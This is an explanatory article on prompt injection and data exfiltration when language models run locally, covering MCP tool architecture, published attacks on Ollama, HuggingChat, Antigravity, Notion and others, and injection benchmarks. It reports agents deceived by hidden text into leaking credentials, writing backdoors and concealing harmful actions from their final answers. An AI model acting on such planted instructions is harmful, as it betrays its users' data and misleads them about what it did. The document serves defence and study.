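# Prompt injection and data theft when language models run locally

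## The parts of a local AI system

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by repeatedly computing which word or part of a word is likely to come next and adding it. Most people use such models through an online service, so whatever they type goes to the provider's computers. A local model runs on hardware that the user or the user's organisation controls, such as a laptop or an office server. Some people choose one to save money or to work offline. Many choose one for privacy, because they can then use the model on a contract or an unreleased program without sending either to a supplier.

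The privacy gained by running a model locally depends on the programs around it. A model by itself only turns text into text. It needs other programs to open a file or look something up on the web, and those have their own authors, network connections and access to the disk. An outsider can exploit this by planting text that the model acts on, or by getting the user to install a program that steals files directly. Either method can lead to data exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of data from a machine or account to an outsider.

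### From the model file to the network

The model is a file, often many gigabytes, containing the numbers that training produced. It does nothing until a model server loads it. This program runs the model and answers requests from other programs. Ollama, a popular model server, downloads model files from the internet, stores them on disk and waits for requests at 127.0.0.1. This is the loopback address, which a computer uses to reach itself, so other machines cannot connect unless someone changes the setting.

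Users usually reach the model server through a chat application, which passes messages back and forth, or through an agent. An agent is a program that lets a model choose and carry out actions in repeated steps, using tools. A tool is a function the agent can run when the model's output calls for it, such as reading a file, running a command or querying a website.

Each of these programs runs under an operating system account, which determines the files it can open. On Linux, Ollama's standard installer uses a separate account for the model server. A coding agent that the developer starts from a terminal normally runs under the developer's own account, so it can open any file the developer can, including saved passwords and keys, even if the model server is confined.

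The last layer is the network, which any of the programs above it may use. In September 2025 the company behind Ollama introduced models that run in a data centre but, according to Ollama's *Cloud models* (2025), behave like regular models in the same tools. An agent can thus send its request to a server program on the same laptop while the model runs on Ollama's cloud service, which makes the word "local" ambiguous. The company says that it does not see prompts that users run locally, and that it processes cloud prompts without storing their content. A setting turns off both the cloud features and web search.

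A system can also run the model locally while some other parts are remote. Raycast, a launcher application with an AI chat, can use a model on the user's machine. According to Raycast's *Local Models*, prompts and answers then stay between the application and the local Ollama server, unless a tool such as image generation has to run on Raycast's servers. The chat history also goes to the cloud if the user has turned on synchronisation.

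### How tools connect: the Model Context Protocol

At first, many agents had their own way of attaching tools. In November 2024, the AI company Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. A developer can write a database connector once and use it with any application that follows the standard.

According to the official overview, Model Context Protocol (2026), the AI application contains one MCP client for each connection to an MCP server, a program that offers tools. "Server" refers to the program's role, not its location, so an MCP server may be a small script on the user's laptop. It differs from the model server, which runs the model and offers no tools.

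Three kinds of message do most of the work:

- The tool list. The client requests it, and the MCP server returns the name of each tool, a description in ordinary language of what the tool does and when to use it, and a definition of the parameters it takes. The application merges the lists from all connected servers and gives them to the model.
- The tool call. The client sends the name of one tool and the values for its parameters.
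- The tool result. The MCP server returns what the tool produced, usually as text, and the application passes it to the model.

A local MCP server generally uses the stdio transport, which Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) specifies. The application starts the server as a process on the same machine, and the two exchange messages through standard input and output, the text channels that every command-line program has. A remote MCP server runs on someone else's infrastructure, and the application reaches it over the web. Sentry, an error-tracking company, runs its official server this way. Stdio keeps messages between the application and the server off the network, but it doesn't limit what else the server does. For example, a local MCP server for a web service still has to contact that service.

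Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) says that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and that the full history stays with the application. This principle limits what the application sends to servers. There is no comparable separation for what servers send back, so descriptions and results from every connected server can reach the same model.

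The current specification dates from 28 July 2026. According to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), it removed the opening handshake and sessions of earlier versions, so every request now carries its own version and capability information. It also lets applications keep a copy of a tool list for a period the server specifies. Three older features were deprecated, including one that let an MCP server request text from the application's model, but all three still work for now (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026).

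### One request, step by step

Suppose a developer keeps a project on GitHub, a site that hosts source code and "issues", which are posts where people report bugs and propose features. She runs a coding agent on her laptop, with a local model in Ollama and a local MCP server for GitHub. She asks the agent to summarize the project's open issues.

1. The agent has already started the GitHub server as a process and fetched its tool list. The server runs under the developer's account. It also holds an access token, a kind of password with which it can act on GitHub in her name.

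2. The agent assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives at one step. It contains the agent's standing instructions, the definitions of the available tools and the developer's sentence. Many agents add an instruction file from the project folder. The agent sends this to Ollama over the loopback address, so nothing has left the laptop yet.

3. The model's output is a tool call, consisting of the name of the issue-listing tool and two values, the project's name and the status "open". So far this is only text. The documentation of a PHP programming library, Nette's *Tool Calling (Function Calling)*, makes the point that the model does not run any code, and that the application decides whether the call happens.

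4. The agent works out which MCP server offers that tool and passes the call to it. Many agents show the call to the user first and wait for approval. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a person should always be able to refuse a call, and that applications should display the values a call contains, so that data does not slip out in them. These are recommendations, and the protocol does not prescribe how an application deals with its user.

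5. The GitHub server sends a request over the internet to GitHub, using the token. This is the first time the developer's request has caused any traffic beyond the laptop. GitHub returns the issues, and the server hands them to the agent as text.

6. The agent adds that text to the context and sends the whole of it to the model again, since the model keeps nothing from the previous step except what the agent sends back. The sample program in Ollama's *Tool calling* does exactly this in a loop: it runs the function, appends the result to the list of messages and calls the model once more, until a response arrives that contains no tool call.

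7. The model now produces the summary, and the loop ends.

Nothing went wrong in this example, and the model ran entirely on the laptop. Still, the request reached an outside service under much wider permissions than the task needed. Listing a project's issues requires only read access to that project. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) warns that users of the GitHub MCP server grant it blanket access to act for them, which may include reading and writing in all their repositories, public and private. A token with a narrower scope would reduce this access. The model has no permissions of its own, so the effects of its output depend on the agent, the account the agent runs under and the tokens its tools hold.

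The text added to the context in step 6 also came from people the developer may never have heard of, since anyone with a GitHub account can usually open an issue on a public project.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Most software handles commands and data separately, but language models have no equivalent separation. For example, a well-written program that looks up a name in a database sends the query and the name separately, so the database never treats the name as a command, whatever characters it contains.

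An application may store a conversation as a list of messages, each with its sender, but software has to convert the list into a single sequence before the model can process it. An example in the *Transformers documentation*, the manual for a widely used Hugging Face library, shows a short chat converted into one string, with special markers indicating where each message begins and ends and whether it came from the user or the assistant. Ollama applies similar templates, which recognise four roles: system, user, assistant and tool. A tool result is therefore part of the same text as the user's messages, under a different label.

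Training teaches models to treat text differently depending on its label, and a model asked to summarise an issue that contains a request will usually do so without acting on the request. But this is a learned tendency, and no component checks whether a sentence came from someone entitled to give instructions before the model acts on it. Better labels alone would not solve the problem, because models are useful when they can follow instructions in the material they read, as when a developer asks an agent to follow the setup steps in a project's documentation.

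Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its user or developer did not intend. In direct injection, that text is in the prompt itself. Someone with access to a company's chatbot may type it in, or, as Red Hat's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* mentions, a legitimate user may submit a prompt that somebody else wrote. On a personal machine, where only the owner types, copied prompts are the main way direct injection could happen.

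Indirect prompt injection arrives in material the model reads while it works, such as a web page, file or tool result. The attacker needs no access to the machine or the chat. In the example above, the attacker would only need to open an issue and wait for the developer to request her summary.

Running the model on the user's own hardware doesn't change any of this. *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI*, published by the browser company Brave, reports tests of two products in 2026. Cotypist is an autocomplete program for Macs whose model runs entirely on the device. Instructions in a local document made it suggest an irrelevant word while the user was typing about the weather, and also suggest the user's credentials. Cotypist cannot act by itself, so the suggestions had no further effect unless the user pressed a key to accept them. The other product,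 Mozilla's Tabstack, is a cloud service that operates web pages for AI agents. Brave's researchers asked it to summarise a page, and hidden text on the page made it copy the conversation into a form on a site they controlled and submit it. Mozilla confirmed a fix on 1 June 2026, and Brave verified it.

Brave did not measure how often such attacks succeed, and two demonstrations are too few to show it. Both products followed planted instructions, but only Tabstack leaked data to an outsider, because only Tabstack could send anything. Injection only requires untrusted text that steers the model, while exfiltration also requires access to private data and a way to send it out. The programmer Simon Willison calls the combination of all three the "lethal trifecta".

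### Persuading the model, or running code beside it

A prompt injection attack succeeds only if the planted text reaches the context, the model follows it, a suitable tool is available, and the agent carries out the call. The attack can be stopped at any of these steps. For example, the model may disregard the text, the user may refuse the call, or the agent may have no tool for sending data.

Hostile code can steal data without going through the model. Local MCP servers are programs that the user downloads and runs, and Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that they run with the same privileges as the client that starts them. It also describes attackers who put a malicious payload in the server itself, or a malicious command in the configuration that launches it. If the developer's GitHub server contained such a payload, it could start copying files at step 1, before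 the model received any input. The approval prompt at step 4 would never appear, because it covers only calls that the model's output requests. For the same reason, the theft would succeed even if the model resisted every injection.

One MCP server can both run hostile code and deceive the model, because its author writes the program and the tool descriptions that go into the model's context. Researchers call hiding instructions in those descriptions tool poisoning. These attacks need different defences. Reading tool calls carefully helps against a deceived model. To guard against hostile code, the user has to check a program before running it, or run it in a sandbox, which limits the files, processes and network addresses it can reach. Egress control, meaning rules on which outside addresses a program may send data to, can work against both attacks if the rules cover the MCP server's process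 as well as the agent's.

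## Why data can leave when the model runs locally

People who run a model locally to keep their data safe are relying on an argument with two premises:

1. Inference, the computation that turns a model's context into output, sends nothing to a third party when it happens on the user's own hardware.
2. Data leaves the machine only through inference.

Running a model locally keeps data on the machine only if the program using the model doesn't send the data out. Many programs that people use with local models do, because they act on the model's output and some of those actions send data over the network.

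### What local inference secures

PromptArmor, a security company that looks for flaws in AI products, says in *Local models do not stop data exfiltration* (August 2026) that the main benefit of running a model on one's own premises is that no third party has to process what the user sends it. A provider's terms may allow it to keep prompts, and attackers may break into its systems, but neither affects someone who never sent the provider anything. A clinic that summarises patients' letters with a local model, for example, doesn't have to find out how long a supplier would store them.

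Local inference can also help with data residency, a requirement that data stay in a particular country or region. An organisation that runs the model where it does business can meet such a requirement regardless of where a provider's data centres are.

Running the model locally also makes the organisation responsible for protecting the model server against threats such as malicious model files and requests that overload the machine. The organisation loses the benefits of running locally if someone switches to a cloud model in the same application, as Ollama allows.

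Running the model locally keeps data from the provider that would normally receive it. An attacker who plants text on a web page can steal data without involving the provider, but needs a program running alongside the model that will send the data out.

### A leak from a local chat application

Ollama's desktop application is designed to run models locally, but PromptArmor got data out of it. PromptArmor's *Unpatched Ollama Vulnerabilities* describes three ways to exfiltrate data and one attack that covers the application with a fake page to collect passwords.

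Two of the three routes depend on how the application displays answers. Models usually format their output in Markdown, a notation for headings, links and images, and some applications also accept HTML, the language of web pages. Both can include an image by giving its web address. To show the image, the application requests it from that address, and the server's owner can see the whole address in the request. If an injection makes the model put part of a private document into the address, that text ends up in the attacker's server log without the user clicking on anything.

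In the password demonstration, a user asked the application for help with an online guide. The guide contained instructions in tiny white text on a white background, which a person would not notice but the model received with the rest of the page. The model followed the instructions and produced HTML. When the application rendered it, a site controlled by the researchers filled the window and stayed there even after the user quit and reopened the application. The researchers' log then recorded the credentials the user typed.

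The other demonstration used the third route, the application's web search tool. The user had already uploaded some documents and again asked about the online guide, which now contained different instructions. The model put data from the documents into a web address on the researchers' domain, and the tool requested that address. None of these attacks required the user to approve an action, so reading approval prompts carefully would not have helped. PromptArmor gives no success rate, so the demonstrations show that the routes existed but not how often a given model would follow the instructions.

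PromptArmor reported the flaws to Ollama on 18 December 2025 and wrote four more times in January and February 2026. It received no response and published its findings on 28 May 2026.

It is unclear whether Ollama has since fixed all of them. A test version of Ollama 0.30.2 included two changes that the developers described as hardening how the app handles web addresses in Markdown. Those changes may have closed the image route, but their descriptions mention neither HTML nor the search tool. PromptArmor's August article describes the HTML flaw in the past tense but does not report a fix. The release notes from 29 October to 21 November 2026, collected in Releasebot's *Ollama Release Notes* (2026), do not mention the findings.

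In the meantime, turning off web search in Ollama's settings should stop data from leaving through searches. The display flaws are in the desktop application, so they do not affect people who use Ollama only as a model server for another program. For them, the risk depends on how safely that program displays output.

### Other ways out

Most published cases involve cloud models. They are still relevant to local models, because the data left through an application or tool that could be connected to either.

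The most familiar way for data to leave is through an image. PromptArmor's *HuggingFace Chat Exfiltrates Data* describes a case in HuggingChat, a web application for chatting with models. A user uploaded a file of confidential quarterly figures and added a web page of customer reviews to the same chat. Hidden text on the page made the model produce a one-pixel-wide image whose address contained the figures. A link can also carry data in its address, but the user has to click it.

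Tools that fetch web pages send out whatever is in the address they request. Search tools can do the same if they accept addresses. In September 2025 the researcher Abi Raghuram showed this in Notion, a note-taking and document service. Willison recounts in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that hidden text in a PDF made Notion's agent put a client list into an address and pass it to the search tool.

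Messaging tools can leak data even when the message doesn't go to the attacker. Slack and Discord automatically fetch any link posted in a chat to show a preview. Willison (2024), in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, explains that a chatbot with access to private data could therefore leak it just by posting a link. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work, had a related flaw in 2026. It could email the user without approval and include external images in the message, so data left when the user opened the email. According to Willison, the leaked data could include links that let anyone download the user's files.

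An agent with shell access can run commands on the computer, so it can more easily get around limits on its other tools. PromptArmor demonstrated this in November 2025 with Antigravity, Google's programming environment. Instructions on a web page led the model to look for credentials in the user's project. The file-reading tools could not open the file that held them, so the model read it with a shell command. A second agent, which operated a web browser, then sent the credentials to an outside site. Antigravity restricted which sites the browser could visit, but Willison points out that the default list of allowed sites included a public service where anyone can set up a page and read the requests sent to it.

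Data can also leave through a shared repository. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes a case involving GitHub's official MCP server in which the agent could read public issues written by strangers, open private repositories, and create pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project. Anyone can see a pull request on a public project, so an attacker could collect the stolen data from GitHub itself without the agent ever contacting an unfamiliar address.

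### Closing the exits in the application

To prevent leaks through the display, PromptArmor recommends changing the application so that HTML in a model's output cannot trigger requests to outside servers. It names three techniques for doing this, all of which work even if the injection has already succeeded.

The application can sanitise the output by removing or rewriting anything dangerous before displaying it. Streamdown, a software library for displaying AI-generated text, lets developers list the addresses that links and images may use. Answers keep their formatting, and images from other addresses do not load.

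A simpler method is to show raw HTML as plain text, so the user sees the code and the application never runs it. The developers of llama.cpp, another program for running local models, did this in its chat interface. The change, shown on the code-review site SemanticDiff, leaves ordinary Markdown formatting in place. Markdown images need their own restriction, because they can cause a request even when the model's output contains no HTML.

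The third technique is a content security policy, a list of the addresses from which a page may load images and other material. The browser, or the browser component inside a desktop application, enforces the list, so even if malicious HTML renders, the browser blocks requests to servers that are not on the list.

Such a policy fails if its list includes a domain that an attacker can use to receive data. Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, had a policy that should have stopped its AI agent from leaking data through images, but the list still included an expired domain. Researchers from Noma Security registered that domain and received the data there. Salesforce corrected the list and restricted the addresses its agent could put in its output. The email application Superhuman allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms, and a form could store data sent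 to it in an image request. Willison reports that an email containing injected instructions made the application send the contents of dozens of other messages to an attacker's form this way. Superhuman issued a fix.

PromptArmor also suggested that HuggingChat ask the user before loading an external image and show the image's full address. An attentive user would then at least have a chance to notice a long string of data in the address.

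These measures protect the display, but a web-fetch tool sends its own requests and needs its own limits. The fetch tool in Anthropic's Claude chat application may open only addresses that the user typed or that came from a web search, so the model cannot make up an address with private data in it. An earlier version of this rule also allowed links found on pages the tool had already fetched. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul got around that version by building a site where the choice of links spelled out information one letter at a time. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following such links.

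### Twenty published vulnerabilities

PromptArmor's August article also lists 20 vulnerabilities that the company found in AI products, dated from December 2023 to August 2026, and classifies them by the component at fault. In ten, the attack bypassed an approval step, or the step failed to prevent the harmful action. Nine involve the display of AI output, mostly through Markdown images. An IBM product is in both groups. The other two are in Antigravity, where the browser agent was at fault, and Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office tasks, where the sandbox's network rules were at fault.

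According to PromptArmor, none of the 20 exploits stemmed from where the model was hosted. Ollama is the only product on the list made for running local models, so the list cannot show that local and cloud systems leak equally often. Taken case by case, however, most of the thefts clearly would not have been prevented by moving the model to the user's machine. An application that loads any image will load it no matter which computer produced the address, and an application without an approval step lacks that protection whichever model it uses.

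Claude Cowork is the most debatable case. Its sandbox allowed traffic only to listed addresses, including Anthropic's own. The attack made the agent upload the user's files to Anthropic's file service under the attacker's account, where the attacker could retrieve them. An application with a local model would have less reason to allow that address, so local hosting might have removed this route. It would not have prevented theft through any other listed service that accepts uploads.

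PromptArmor selected these 20 cases from what it says are hundreds. It sells a service that monitors companies' AI suppliers for such flaws, so it has a commercial interest in persuading readers that local hosting is not enough. But other researchers demonstrated the leaks at Salesforce and Notion, so the evidence for the mechanism does not come from PromptArmor alone.

### The lethal trifecta as a test

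Willison's lethal trifecta offers a quicker test than checking every known way for data to leave, especially as new ones keep turning up. A system is open to theft by injection if it combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Untrusted content includes any text or image that an attacker could have influenced. Running the model locally removes none of the three. The test has to cover all the connected tools together. A tool that reads private notes and another that fetches web pages may each seem safe, but together they meet all three conditions, because fetching a page brings in untrusted text and sends out an address, which can contain private data. Willison argues that MCP makes this easy to overlook because it encourages people to combine tools from different sources. A vendor can block the ways data leaves its own product, but it can't control what users connect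 to it.

The table applies the test to several setups, including the coding agent described earlier.

| Setup | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local model in a plain-text chat, no tools, only the user's own writing | Yes | No | No |
| Ollama's desktop application, as PromptArmor tested it | Uploaded documents | Web pages | Images, HTML, web search |
| Coding agent with a local model and a GitHub server | Files, private repositories | Public issues | Pull requests, comments |
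| Mozilla's Tabstack, as Brave tested it | The conversation | Web pages | Web forms |
| Cotypist, the on-device autocomplete program | Credentials | Documents | Only through the user |
| Agent on a machine with no network | Local files | Files brought in from outside | Only through a person |

Willison advises removing at least one of three things from an agent: access to private data, exposure to outside material, or the ability to send data out. He doubts that filters for detecting injections are a substitute, because an attacker can keep rephrasing an instruction until one version gets through. In his view, a filter that stops 95% of attacks would fail by the standards of web security. The ability to send data out is usually the easiest to remove, since an agent without private data or outside material is much less useful.

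Anthropic's test results for its coding agent, Claude Code, are the best evidence against such a strict view. The company commissioned Trajectory Labs to test the agent in auto mode, in which software decides whether to allow an action instead of asking the user each time. In 720 attempts across 72 injection scenarios, no attack succeeded against three recent Claude models. Willison welcomed the result in August 2026 but wanted more independent confirmation. He also doubted that auto mode could protect a user when a project's ordinary-looking setup instructions call for a malicious package. The test covered large cloud models with Anthropic's own safeguards, so someone running a smaller local model in a different agent cannot assume the same protection.

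Closing the routes by which data can leave can also be harder than it sounds. In June 2026 OpenAI began offering Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing network requests using fixed rules rather than a model's judgement. Willison praised the design, but by November researchers had bypassed it through a since-patched flaw in the preview of HTML content, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026).

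The trifecta can show that data theft through injection is possible, but not how likely it is. It does not cover hostile code or harms other than theft. Those other harms matter most for systems that have no way of their own to send data out.

### An autocomplete program that cannot send anything

Cotypist, which runs on the user's device, has two of the three parts. Brave's researchers got it to suggest a user's credentials. They reported the problem on 1 June 2026, and the company behind Cotypist confirmed it the next day.

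To get a password this way, an attacker would need the user to accept the suggestion while writing something the attacker could later read, such as an email or a public comment, and then send it. This is possible because Cotypist works in every Mac application and people accept suggestions quickly. It is still far less dangerous than the Tabstack flaw, where the data left without the user confirming anything. Tabstack accepts an instruction meant to restrict what the agent does, but none is set by default.

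The contrast does not show that local models are safer. If Cotypist could submit web forms, the same injection could send the credentials to an outsider. Brave also notes that local models are usually less powerful and suggests that this makes them worse at telling malicious instructions from legitimate ones.

### A machine with no network

Disconnecting the computer is the most thorough way to remove the third part. Suppose an analyst uses a local agent to work on confidential files on a laptop with no network connection. The second premise is still false of software in general, but that makes no difference here because no program on the laptop can send anything.

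Injected text can still reach the model through the documents the analyst has to bring in. One of them might contain instructions to leave a risk out of a summary or to recommend a particular supplier. The resulting wrong answer would benefit the attacker even if no data left. OpenAI similarly warns that in Lockdown Mode, an injection in an uploaded file can still affect the behaviour or accuracy of a response. If the agent can also change files, it could damage them.

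Code is a greater concern, because people often write it on one machine and run it on another. An agent influenced by an injection might write a program that contains a security weakness or an instruction to send data somewhere. Either could be harmless on the laptop but dangerous once someone installs the program on a connected server, so people still need to review and test the code before it leaves the laptop.

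People can also carry data out. An injection might cause the agent to copy details from a confidential file into an unrelated report, which the analyst then moves to another computer and emails to a client. The Copilot Cowork flaw involved a similar delay, since the data left only when the user opened a message the agent had written earlier. Saving reports as plain text removes images that could load later, but someone still has to check the text for information that doesn't belong there.

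Few people can work entirely offline. Egress control, which lets the agent reach only the services it needs, is more practical, though each permitted service has to be checked as a possible way for data to leave.

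## How easily local models follow injected instructions

Models differ widely in how often they follow injected instructions. Brave suggested that local models are easier to fool. Tests from 2025 and 2026 support this in some cases and contradict it in others, partly because "local" covers very different models.

### Size, safety training and monitoring

A model's size is the number of its parameters, the values set during training. A model for an ordinary laptop may have three or eight billion, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). Kimi K3 is too large for any laptop, but an organisation can run it on its own servers because it is an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the model file for download.

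The best open-weight models are not far behind closed ones in general ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a closed model that OpenAI had released six months earlier (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). But general ability is a poor predictor of whether a model will follow injected instructions.

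A model's safety training is separate from its size. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and, increasingly, to distrust instructions in documents. The downloaded model file includes the results of this training.

A cloud provider can use extra software to check prompts and outputs, block suspicious ones and close the accounts of people who keep attempting attacks. This monitoring doesn't come with a local model, so anyone who runs one has to add such checks or do without them. Comparing a monitored cloud model with a local model that lacks these checks therefore measures the provider's software as well as the model.

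### Quesma's and Cisco's tests of gpt-oss

In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model in two sizes, with about 20 and 120 billion parameters. The smaller one, gpt-oss-20b, can run on a well-equipped laptop. The software company Quesma tested it that October, and *The security paradox of local LLMs* (Migdal, 2025) describes two attacks.

In one attack, the prompt asked for an ordinary web program with an extra feature, described as a harmless surprise. The feature was a backdoor that let an outsider run code on the server. The model wrote it in 95% of 100 attempts with the best prompt and in 86% of 800 attempts with other variants. The lower figure better reflects typical behaviour, because the higher one comes from a prompt picked for its success. The other attack asked the model a rapid series of trivial questions, then requested a script that would, in disguised form, download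 and run an outsider's code. It worked in 43.5% of attempts. Running that script would immediately compromise the developer's machine.

Migdal's figures measure how readily gpt-oss-20b writes harmful code when someone disguises the purpose. Migdal gave the model these prompts directly, as a user would. In an indirect injection, the model would also have to depart from the user's task to fulfil the request. Migdal lists ways the text could reach the model, such as documentation or a comment on GitHub, but gives no success rate for them.

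They are also weak evidence that local models do worse than cloud models. Migdal only spot-checked GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time. It seemed to resist the backdoor prompt, and the other attack worked on it less often, but Migdal gives no numbers.

Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested both sizes of gpt-oss in 2026, along with two "safeguard" variants that OpenAI had trained to classify unsafe text. The tests mostly concerned jailbreaks, which are prompts that users write to get a model to produce material its developer has prohibited. Indirect injections differ in that the user is the victim rather than the attacker.

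| Model | Attack success, one message | Attack success, several messages |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 7.2% | 61.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 14.2% | 79.6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 12.3% | 78.6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 17.6% | 91.8% |

The larger model did better in both pairs. Since the models in each pair have the same developer and purpose, comparing them gives better evidence about the effect of size than comparing models from different companies. The safeguard variants did worse than the standard models, but OpenAI did not design them for conversation and recommends the standard models for chat. The high success rates for attacks that used several messages matter less for injection, because someone who plants text on a web page usually can't read the model's replies and try again in the same conversation. Cisco tested the models without any of the protections an application might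 add.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) reports that agents using DeepSeek's open-weight R1-0528 model were on average 12 times as likely as agents using leading US models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. CAISI measured jailbreaking separately because jailbreak results cannot substitute for injection results. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

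### Benchmarks of tool-using agents

In a benchmark for indirect injection, researchers give an agent an ordinary task and plant an instruction in something it will read. They record attack success, meaning that the agent did what the attacker wanted, and often task success, meaning that it did what the user wanted. Both measures matter because a model that can't complete any task may look safe if only attack success is recorded.

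Many later benchmarks build on *AgentDojo* (2024), which began with 97 tasks and 629 security test cases. Its agents work in simulated email, banking, travel and messaging systems, and the injected text appears where an outsider could realistically put it, such as in the body of an email (*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, 2026). A program then checks the state of the system, for example whether money has moved. CAISI later added injected instructions with more harmful goals, including sending all of a user's cloud files to an unknown recipient, and frequently got the agent it tested to carry them out.

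*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) is closer to the situation of a developer with a coding agent. The researchers gave 19 models 40 tasks in isolated environments where the models could run any shell command. They planted instructions from 56 attack scenarios in file contents, file names, configuration files, terminal output and archives. The attackers' goals included stealing keys, creating administrator accounts and installing unverified programs. Seven were open-weight models that the researchers ran on their own server. The table shows these seven and three cloud models. Another language model judged both kinds of success.

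| Model | Attack success | Task success without attack | Task success under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 29.9% | 17.5% | 13.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.0% | 45.0% | 36.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.7% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 13.8% | 72.5% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4% | 65.0% | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 20.9% | 72.5% | 62.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.7% | 67.5% | 63.1% |
| GPT-5 (cloud) | 26.3% | 92.5% | 94.3% |
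| GPT-5.4 (cloud) | 12.6% | 92.5% | 87.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (cloud) | 8.4% | 75.0% | 52.6% |

Across the whole benchmark, attack success averages 20.2% for the seven open-weight models and 19.2% for the twelve cloud models. These averages are close, but many of the cloud models are small, cheap or old. The lowest cloud rate, 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, is misleading because a spending limit cut its runs short. All the rates are probably somewhat too low, since the judging model tended to miss compromises that human reviewers caught.

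The rates also depend on the agent program. Nguyen and colleagues repeated attacks that had worked in their simple test agent in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, using the same models. Only 102 of 456 worked again. Some of the others would probably have failed in the original agent too, because an attack that works once often fails on a second try. The comparison used only cloud models, so the size of the effect for local models is unknown.

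The gap between open and closed models was clearer when people wrote the attacks. The security company Gray Swan held a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. An attack counted as successful if it caused the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, left no sign of it in the agent's final answer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers had asked providers to turn off their additional filters, so the results mainly reflect the models themselves.

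Overall, the four open-weight models resisted injected instructions less well than the Claude and GPT families, although the worst performer, Gemini, is a closed model. When the researchers ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model they could be run on, Qwen3 VL 235B followed 53%, Kimi K2 30% and Claude Opus 4.5 2.5%. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while none of those that had succeeded against Qwen worked on Opus.

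*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tests tool poisoning through MCP tool descriptions, with 1,348 test cases built around 353 real tools from 45 MCP servers. An attack counted as successful if the model produced a call to a legitimate tool that would carry out the attacker's goal. The average success rate over 20 model settings was 36.5%. Among open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 reached 70.9% and Microsoft's Phi-4 70.2%, while Llama-3.1-8B reached 14.1% and Mistral 8.3%. The closed models varied about as much, from 14.9% for GPT-3.5-turbo to 72.8% for o1-mini. *MCPTox* does not report task success, so a low rate may mean that a model resisted the attack or that it was too weak to carry it out.

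### Why a more capable model can be easier or harder to hijack

An injected instruction works only if the model picks it out of the surrounding text, connects it with the task and produces a correct tool call. A weak model may fail at any of these steps. In *MCPTox*, attacks failed mostly because the model ignored the planted text, and every model refused in fewer than 3% of cases. Llama-3.1 followed the planted text more often at 70 billion parameters (24.6%) than at 8 billion (14.1%). Qwen3-8b has a reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem in text before answering. Turning it on raised attack success from 14.0% to 41.8%.

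In *INFUSE*, GPT-5 often treated planted instructions as necessary steps in the user's task and carried them out. It still finished the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so most users would have had little reason to suspect anything.

A more capable model is also better able to recognize injected instructions, if its developer has trained it to resist them. In the Gray Swan competition, the attack success rate within the Claude family fell as capability rose, from 1.3% for Haiku 4.5 to 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. Reasoning seemed to help Kimi K2, which followed 35% of the repeated attacks without it and 30% with it.

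A model's size alone predicts little about how often it follows injected instructions. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are often more vulnerable, but their own figures for Qwen3 with reasoning go up and down: 41.8% at 8 billion parameters, 27.1% at 14 billion, 58.5% at 32 billion and 50.6% at 235 billion. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) reports that the rate for the older Qwen2.5 fell from 47.0% at 7 billion parameters to 42.5% at 14 billion, though the 14-billion version was compressed to fit on one graphics card, as people often do at home, which may have affected the result. Llama-3.1-8B, which did ordinary tasks about as well, followed only 27.1% of the attacks.

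How easily a model is manipulated also depends on the kind of attack. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) examines models that sort documents by relevance and finds that larger Qwen3 and Gemma-3 models were usually easier to manipulate. But one type of attack succeeded 99.9% of the time against the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, more often than against any of the larger ones.

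Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak relation between models' resistance to injection and their scores on a difficult science test, and this relation could easily have arisen by chance. They conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability. Someone choosing a local model therefore needs injection test results for that model, preferably in the agent they plan to use.

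A quick test at home is a poor way to measure how easily a local model follows injected instructions. *RIPA* (2026), a study of robots controlled by language models, reports that with five runs per attack, every model seemed either fully immune or fully vulnerable. Its larger test, with 100 runs per attack, showed that such small samples could overstate or understate a model's vulnerability.

### Attackers who keep trying

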